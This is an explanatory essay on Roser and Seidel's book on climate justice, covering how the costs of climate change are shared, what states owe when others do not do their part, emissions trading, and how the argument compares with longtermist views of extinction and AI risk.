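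Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, answers with a story about three cafés. Andrew wants to impress Clare, so he spreads a rumour that Betty's café has rats, and Betty's customers move to Clare's. Dave's café does equally well because lightning has made a tree outside it unusually beautiful. Clare and Dave are both innocent, but it would be odd for them to split the cost of helping Betty equally. If Clare keeps the extra income, Andrew's plan succeeds, so she has a reason to hand it over that Dave lacks.

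The story does show that unjust gains can differ from luck, but emissions are a poor match for it. The mill owner burned coal to sell cloth, not to enrich people in 2026, so they have no such plan to defeat. Duus-Otterstrom mentions this problem but doubts that it is decisive. He also admits that most individual emissions may not have been wrong, and that the benefits may be too hard to isolate and measure.

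The non-identity problem also applies to the beneficiary pays principle. We usually decide whether something benefited people by comparing how well off they are with how well off they would have been without it. People who owe their existence to industrialization would not have existed without it, so the principle would need another account of benefit. Some beneficiaries are also still poor, and if we excuse them because they cannot afford to pay, we are already taking ability to pay into account.

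### The far-reaching proposal

The ability-to-pay principle avoids all these questions about the past and never charges people who have nothing to spare. But it ignores who caused the problem. Two equally rich countries pay the same, even if one switched to clean energy decades ago while the other went on burning coal. Critics add that the principle assumes the rich have a duty to help others, which not everyone accepts.

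Roser and Seidel combine the ability to pay principle with the polluter pays principle. In chapter 16, "A Far-Reaching Proposal", they object to discussing emission rights and compensation separately from poverty and development. As Neugebauer quotes them, richer countries should, in line with their responsibility, help people affected by climate change adapt and, in line with their ability to pay, enable poorer countries to become more prosperous without high emissions.

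Suppose that 40 of the 100 in the example goes to adaptation and 60 to low-carbon development. A and B are the richer countries, and A's past emissions are twice B's, so A pays about 27 of the adaptation costs and B pays about 13. For low-carbon development, A pays 42 and B pays 18. In total, A pays about 69, B pays about 31 and C pays nothing.

This division has a clear rationale. Paying for someone's sea wall makes up for a danger one has helped to create, so it is natural to share that cost according to responsibility. Lifting people out of poverty would be a duty even if the climate were stable, so it makes sense to base that share on ability to pay. The proposal also separates who should act from who should pay. For example, C can build solar plants instead of coal plants while A and B cover the extra cost.

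The proposal is also less sensitive to the dispute about historical emissions. With the invented figures for emissions after 1990, A and B would share the cost of adaptation equally, and A's total would fall by 7, from 69 to 62. Under the polluter pays principle alone, A's bill would fall by 20 and C's would double.

Roser had earlier kept these subjects further apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Climate Justice* lists his 2006 paper with Meyer among works that treat climate change separately from other questions of justice. Separating them simplifies the problem. It might also help governments agree on emissions even if they disagree about global justice in general, whereas requiring them to settle everything else first could lead to deadlock.

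In *Climate justice and historical emissions* (2010), Meyer and Roser treat the distribution of emission rights separately from the costs of coping with climate change. Even so, they reject equal shares and argue that developing countries should receive more emission rights per head than rich ones, because rich countries already hold more of the benefits of past emissions.

In the handbook chapter *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, Caney argues against separation because how much protection people are owed, and how much we may ask others to pay for it, both depend on a general view of what people are entitled to. If everyone is entitled to enough, for instance, neither warming nor climate policy may push anyone below that level. This seems right in principle, and the table supports it, since we cannot explain what is wrong with charging C 10 without mentioning that its people are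 poor. The risk of deadlock is real and gives negotiators a reason to agree on less than justice requires, but it does not show that justice requires less.

### When others do not do their part

So far the example has assumed that everyone pays. Suppose B refuses to pay its 31. The question is then whether A, which has paid its 69, must also cover some of the gap, which philosophers call taking up the slack. One answer is that A has done its fair share and owes nothing more. According to Brandstedt, Roser and Seidel concede that the extra burden is unfair to A but weigh it against a much worse injustice, the great harm that future people, who had no part in B's refusal, will otherwise suffer.

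Roser had defended this view at length with Sabine Hohl. Pölzler (2011), in *Comment on Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser*, explains that they think a state may have to take up the slack if it can afford to, if the extra effort protects human rights, and if this protection outweighs the unfairness. One worry is that this will backfire, because other states may do less once they see someone else doing their work. Hohl and Roser reply in *Stepping in for the Polluters* that a state can make its extra cuts quietly or help in other ways, such as paying for adaptation or taking political action. Schwenkenbecher, in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, also concludes that willing states ought to take up the slack even though it is unfair to them.

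Pölzler finds the argument convincing but doubts that it matters much in practice. A state can take up slack only if it is rich and has already done its own share, and few states meet both conditions. When he wrote, Norway, the Netherlands, Canada and several other rich countries were missing their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The slack is also so large that a few willing states could cover only a little of it. These states have other duties too, and no state should spend 80 or 90 percent of the resources it has for moral causes on the climate while neglecting people who are suffering now.

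He adds that if duties depend on motivation, as some philosophers hold, states may have no duty to take up slack, because hardly any would want to. This last argument proves too much, because it would also excuse B from its original 31, which B does not want to pay but still owes.

Brandstedt raises the further difficulty that asking more of those who comply could lead some of them to stop. If one of two younger siblings abandons a joint task, the other may well give up too rather than finish it alone. John Broome, like Rendall, would pass costs on to future people, because he thinks governments will sign an effective treaty only if it costs them nothing. He considers this unjust but better than no treaty.

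Routledge lists a similar question about individuals among those the book addresses: should I live a green life even if nobody else makes an effort? Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that individuals have no duty to cut their emissions, because one person's emissions make no difference, but that they should press their governments to act. Avram Hiller objects that one vote almost certainly makes no difference either. He thinks it is wrong to do something when an easily available alternative has a lower expected harm, even if the expected harm is small. Hiller's position is more consistent, and it does not depend on what others do.

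### Ways of cutting emissions

Chapter 18 deals with population, technology and affluence. A country's emissions equal its population times consumption per person times emissions per unit of consumption, so a government can try to reduce any of the three. Some philosophers favour limiting population, and Sarah Conly argues that couples have a right to no more than one child. The ecofeminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva object that programmes to limit population reinforce control over women's bodies and blame countries that emit little.

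The example supports the second half of their objection. If current emissions follow the old proportions, having a tenth fewer people in C would reduce the total by 1 percent, while consuming a tenth less per person in A would reduce it by 6 percent. New technology may spare people both sacrifices, but it can hurt the poor in other ways. For example, dams displace communities, and growing crops for fuel can raise food prices.

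The next chapter is about emissions trading, in which governments cap total emissions, hand out or sell permits up to the cap, and let the holders trade them. If one factory can avoid a tonne of emissions for $20 and another only for $80, the first will cut that tonne and sell its permit to the second. Total emissions stay at the cap, and the cut costs $60 less than if the second factory had made it. The chapter's subtitle, "A Modern Sale of Indulgences?", compares this to the medieval church's sale of relief from punishment for sins. Neugebauer reports that the book accepts the comparison, although the English subtitle phrases it as a question.

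The comparison is strongest where there is no cap. Someone who pays for tree planting to offset a flight may feel free to fly more. Under a strict cap, a buyer can emit an extra tonne only if somebody else gives one up. Whether the result is fair depends on who initially got the permits. If the three countries received equal shares per person and kept emitting in their old proportions, A would have to buy 50 permits and B 10, all from C. Under grandfathering, nobody would have to buy any, and C would earn nothing.

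Chapter 20 is about fair procedures, including whether democracies need redesigning to make climate policy more effective. People who will live in 2150 have no vote on decisions that affect them deeply, and many people in poor countries have little say in those decisions today. Appointing someone to speak for future people could help, but would also take some power away from voters. Climate engineering makes the problem acute, since one country could change the weather for all the others without asking them.

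### Principles and negotiations

Brandstedt also reviews Henry Shue's *Climate Justice: Vulnerability and Protection* (2014) and the anthology *Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (2016), which Roser edited with Clare Heyward, and his doubts about whether such principles can guide negotiations apply to both. Shue suggests that the usual principles may lead to much the same policies, and in the example A and B each pay a similar amount under either the polluter or the ability principle. If that is generally true, philosophers gain little by refining the principles further while most states fall short of all of them.

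*Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* observes that governments' disputes closely track the philosophers' debate about the three cost principles. India's climate pledge says that countries trying to secure a "right to grow" for their people should not have to feel guilty, and Donald Trump appealed to fairness when he took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. But these examples also show that governments can use the same vocabulary and still disagree about who owes what.

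In his chapter in the anthology, Roser looks for the least unjust policy that people are already motivated to accept. For example, he recommends measures that also clean the air or save money, and ways of deferring costs. Brandstedt welcomes this but warns that philosophers who only give feasible advice may stop examining background injustice. He suggests working out principles for the states that actually negotiate, and letting concerns such as competitiveness and reputation partly determine what is fair. That seems risky, because a country whose industry depends on coal has the most competitiveness to lose, and counting that loss in its favour would bring back something close to grandfathering.

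Megan Blomfield's one criticism of the book is about whom it addresses. Roser and Seidel usually ask what "we" should do about climate change. Often "we" seems to mean everyone alive today, but at other times it means people who notice climate change on hikes in the Alps, consider flying to Spain for a short holiday, or harm farmers in poor countries by taking the car. Blomfield, who counts herself among these wealthy people, sees some sense in addressing them, because the privileged most urgently need to recognise their duties. But she does not want climate justice to be a conversation in which the advantaged decide what to do for everyone else. She blames the whole field, including her own work, more than she blames Roser and Seidel.

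## How the argument compares with longtermism

Longtermists share Roser and Seidel's concern for people who will live long after us, but they draw more radical conclusions from it. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version, arguing that in our most important decisions, the effects that matter most are those from about a century from now onward. Their paper does not discuss *Climate Justice*, which appeared four years earlier, but other philosophers have written directly about two parts of the comparison: whether human extinction would wrong anyone, and whether many small benefits add up to a large one.

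### The case for strong longtermism

The argument for longtermism starts from the number of people who could live in the future. If humanity lasts about a million years, roughly as long as other mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, about 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate because it leaves out space settlement and conscious computers. Their main estimate is 10²⁴.

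They then argue that we can affect this future in ways we can foresee. The effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable, but a few outcomes would last. Extinction is permanent, and a dictatorship that used artificial intelligence to crush every rebellion might be nearly permanent. Making such an outcome even slightly less likely would improve the prospects of everyone who could live afterwards.

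Greaves and MacAskill measure this improvement by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. Their own example uses a cut a hundred times smaller and still arrives at a million lives. By comparison, they estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so saving 100 million people that way would cost $400 billion.

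So far the argument only ranks outcomes, so they add a premise about high stakes to derive a duty. On this premise, we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral constraint rules it out, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think people in rich countries usually meet these conditions when they choose a charity or a career.

### Rights and possible lives

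Roser and Seidel base the duty to future people on the rights of those who will live. The calculation above also counts the lives of people who will exist only if we act. Suppose one policy leads to a population of 5 billion and another to 10 billion, and everyone in both is equally well off and has more than enough. Neither policy violates the rights of anyone in these populations, but the second produces twice as much total well-being.

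Greaves and MacAskill consider an objection based on the non-identity problem: the value of future lives cannot create duties when our choice also determines who will live. They answer that this objection is too strong, because it would also threaten the duty to fight climate change, which will mostly harm people not yet born. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, still thinks the non-identity problem gives plausible grounds for rejecting the inference from value to duty.

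By appealing to a threshold, the book lets readers accept Mogensen's point and keep the duty to mitigate. Someone can believe in a duty to prevent famine in 2150 without believing in a duty to bring more happy people into the world. But longtermists also care whether people above the threshold could have been much better off.

The two views agree more closely about time. Greaves and MacAskill, like defenders of a rights-based view, reject pure time preference, but if they are wrong to do so, the longtermist argument is weakened more. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a life in 1,000 years would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and most of the 10¹⁴ future lives would add almost nothing to the total.

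### Extinction

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the greater difference was between the two wars, because humanity could recover from the first, while the second would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Most people would probably say the greater difference is between peace and the first war.

It is hard to agree with him if only the rights of people who will exist count, because extinction leaves no later people whose rights anyone could violate. If 8 billion people are alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion of them and the second kills 80 million more. Those additional deaths are terrible, but the difference is much smaller than the one between peace and the first war.

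The obvious reply is that extinction wrongs the people who are alive when it happens. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) develops this reply from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. If so, it is hard to say what would be wrong with extinction that happened because everyone happily chose not to have children.

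This reply gives us a reason to prevent extinction, but a much weaker one than longtermists have. The table shows how much weaker for three projects that Greaves and MacAskill discuss. For AI safety, they assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion, well spent, would prevent it in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The last column is calculated from their figures for the roughly 8 billion people alive today, on the assumption that an AI catastrophe would kill them all.

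| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives | Only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 100 | 0.008 |

The last column understates the case for the middle two projects because it leaves out the victims of asteroids and pandemics that humanity would survive. AI safety saves about a third as many lives as bednets if only people alive today count, but 4,000 times as many if 10¹⁴ future people also count.

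Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the assumption behind this contrast, arguing that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to come into existence. If they are right, a theory based on claims could give extinction as much weight as longtermism does. But its defenders would have to explain why couples who decide against children do not wrong the children they could have had.

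A rights-based view faces a worse difficulty if Parfit's first war leaves the survivors' descendants in misery for centuries. All of them would live below the threshold, while extinction would leave nobody below it. A rule of simply minimizing rights violations could then rank extinction as the better outcome. Defenders of rights can answer that rights limit what we may do to people, and that nobody may kill the survivors to prevent violations of their descendants' rights. This seems right, but then we need more than rights to decide which of the two futures to hope for.

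A rights-based argument applies more easily to lasting disasters that people survive than to extinction. A permanent AI-backed dictatorship would violate the rights of everyone born under it, so Roser and Seidel's argument supports a duty to prevent it without counting the value of possible lives. Greaves and MacAskill also note that their case for AI safety, unlike their case for preventing extinction, does not depend on whether it is good to add happy people to the world.

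### Small chances and large numbers

Greaves and MacAskill have little hard evidence for their AI figures. They rely partly on surveys in which experts typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 5 percent, and then assume a much lower figure to be cautious. In his 2017 paper, Roser defends using even weakly supported probabilities, which rules out the objection that we should omit such risks from the calculation because nobody knows their real probability.

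This brings him closer to longtermists, but it does not settle how to treat probabilities. Longtermists typically multiply them by the value at stake, whereas someone who puts rights first may refuse to allow a likely violation in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it almost certainly lets 1,000 people die for nothing. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They reply that society can often change the odds by more than one in a million, and that wearing a seat belt against a risk that small isn't fanatical. They concede the reply is less convincing for a single donor, whose $10,000 might reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten billion.

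In an article in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), Marina Moreno asks whether the number of people affected should count at all. She starts with a case from the philosopher John Taurek. Five people each need a fifth of a supply of medicine to survive, and a sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek argues that the five surviving would be better for each of them and worse for David, but that no one person suffers five deaths. On this view, we should give the five and David an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin.

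Someone who rejects adding up different people's claims might still focus on the far future, since the person with the strongest claim to help probably lives then. Moreno argues that probability changes this. Suppose we can reduce the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 1,000 people on one ship, or for each of 1,000 people with a dangerous disease. Either way, we save one person in expectation. But everyone on the ship lives or dies together, so there is only a 0.1 percent chance that we save anybody. The patients' fates are independent, so we have about a 63 percent chance of saving at least one.

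Preventing extinction resembles the ship example, because extinction happens either to everyone or to no one. If we cannot add up people's claims, the enormous number of people does not make up for the tiny chance of helping any of them. Moreno concludes that we should focus on the near and medium term, where our chances of success are higher, though she would support work on extinction risks that we can reduce substantially.

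Greaves and MacAskill reply that we need to add up small benefits. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could improve any other person's prospects only very slightly, yet he may have had a duty to fight. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, thinks they fail to show that views like Taurek's are clearly mistaken. Heikkinen also thinks longtermists should argue against such views instead of trying to accommodate them.

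Roser does not share Taurek's view that numbers don't count. In the strong sufficientarianism he defended with Meyer, no number of luxuries can outweigh a need, but numbers still count among people who are all below the threshold. A one-in-a-million chance of sparing 10¹⁴ people a life below the threshold would therefore protect 100 million people in expectation, as in the longtermist calculation.

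### What people owe and what helps most

Roser and Seidel also differ from longtermists in asking what each party owes. A longtermist donor asks where another $1,000 would do the most good, and the answer depends on what others already fund. If governments spend billions on clean energy, her money may achieve more in a field they neglect. In the previous section's example, by contrast, country A owes 69 because of its emissions and wealth, and it would still owe that amount even if another cause could make better use of the money.

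Roser and Seidel's approach also takes into account who created a danger. Nobody causes an asteroid strike, so only ability to pay can determine who should fund the search for asteroids. Companies that build dangerous AI systems do create a risk, and this is a reason to charge them for reducing it, much as polluters should pay for adaptation. An expected value calculation gives risks of the same size equal weight, regardless of their source.

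A donor could address both questions by first paying her share of the damage from emissions and then giving the rest of her money where it helps most. MacAskill's view allows this, since he accepts that special relationships and reciprocity also affect what we ought to do. But the premise about high stakes lets a large enough gain override minor obligations, and a longtermist could say that one person's share of a sea wall in Bangladesh is minor.

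### Climate change among other risks

The difference affects how urgent climate change seems. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. As Johannes Kattan reports in the Intergenerational Justice Review, Ord put it at 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours, and 1 in 6 overall. Ord therefore considered AI a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe, though Kattan warns that such numbers look more reliable than they are.

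*On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser 2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that warming of 7 to 10°C would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries that contributed least to it. MacAskill calls this a "colossal injustice", but he finds it hard to see how even this much warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization. Roser and Seidel think the injustice is enough to establish an urgent duty, while a longtermist who compares causes would give climate change lower priority because of the doubt about collapse.

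Critics such as Émile Torres accuse longtermists of making the climate crisis seem less serious than it is. A 2022 reply on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that John Halstead, one of the writers Torres criticizes, calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world. Halstead claims that some other problems matter more.

Nir Eyal (2022), in *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, argues that longtermists underrate climate change even by their own standards. Eyal is a bioethicist at Rutgers University who helped start effective altruism activities at Harvard. First, he argues, warming could feed on itself until much of the planet became uninhabitable. Second, heat, migration and water shortages could lead to war between nuclear-armed neighbours such as India and Pakistan, and disputes over climate damage could make countries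 less willing to cooperate against other dangers. Third, warming could make life worse for a very long time.

Eyal's third reason comes closest to the book. He thinks we may have stronger reasons to improve the lives of people who will exist than to create more happy people, so longtermists who are unsure about this should give extra weight to protecting the quality of future lives. One reader objected that the damage would probably last much less than 1,000 years, while humanity could survive for billions. Eyal expects the damage to last longer, but he agrees that work on AI safety and biosecurity tends to be much more urgent for a longtermist. He still makes the modest and plausible claim that some climate projects, such as research on removing carbon from the air, could be better than some projects on more dangerous risks.

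Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, approaches the gravest risks through human rights, arguing that people alive today already have duties based on the rights of people who will live later. His argument depends on three conditions: people with human rights will exist, our actions can affect those rights, and basic needs for food, water and safe homes will stay much the same. He adds that giving these future rights less weight is discrimination. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position, ruling that people not yet born have no fundamental rights of their own but that the state can have a duty to protect future generations.

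Herrler's argument works well for risks that would leave later people in terrible conditions. It has more difficulty with extinction, which would make his first assumption false. He replies that existential risks threaten future people's living conditions, not their status as rights holders, but this answers the objection only if some people survive. The court's idea of a duty that does not depend on anyone's present rights might also cover extinction, though such a duty would need a different justification.

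Counting only people alive today would not necessarily put climate change first either. If Ord's figure for AI were right and such a catastrophe killed everyone, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people would be 800 million. A rights-based view would then have to treat AI as an emergency even if it gave no weight to the trillions who might live later.

### Roser on effective altruism and AI

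Roser has since written about where effort does the most good. The University of Fribourg lists his 2022 chapter "Effective Altruism as Egyptian Gold for Christians", whose title alludes to an old Christian idea that believers may adopt what is valuable in outsiders' thought. In 2026 he published *All the Lives You Can Change* with David Zhang and J. D. Bauman, a guide to effective altruism for Christians. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they advise readers to judge causes by how important and neglected they are and how likely one's actions are to help. They regard every person as equally valuable but think that some ways of giving achieve far more than others, according to a New Books Network summary.

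"Climate Justice: An Introduction" also discusses longtermism. Roser and Seidel clearly disagree with Taurek about whether to add up deaths, since they write that if every person matters, preventing a million deaths matters a million times. This claim is about people who would otherwise die, so it leaves open whether we should also count people who would otherwise never be born.

Roser now describes his focus as economic growth, climate justice, animal ethics and AI risks. He says that as a liberal political philosopher and a Christian he is "not the most natural audience" for effective altruism, but he finds its insights almost always relevant. His interest in AI risks does not by itself make him a longtermist, because a danger to billions of people alive today is reason enough to study those risks.
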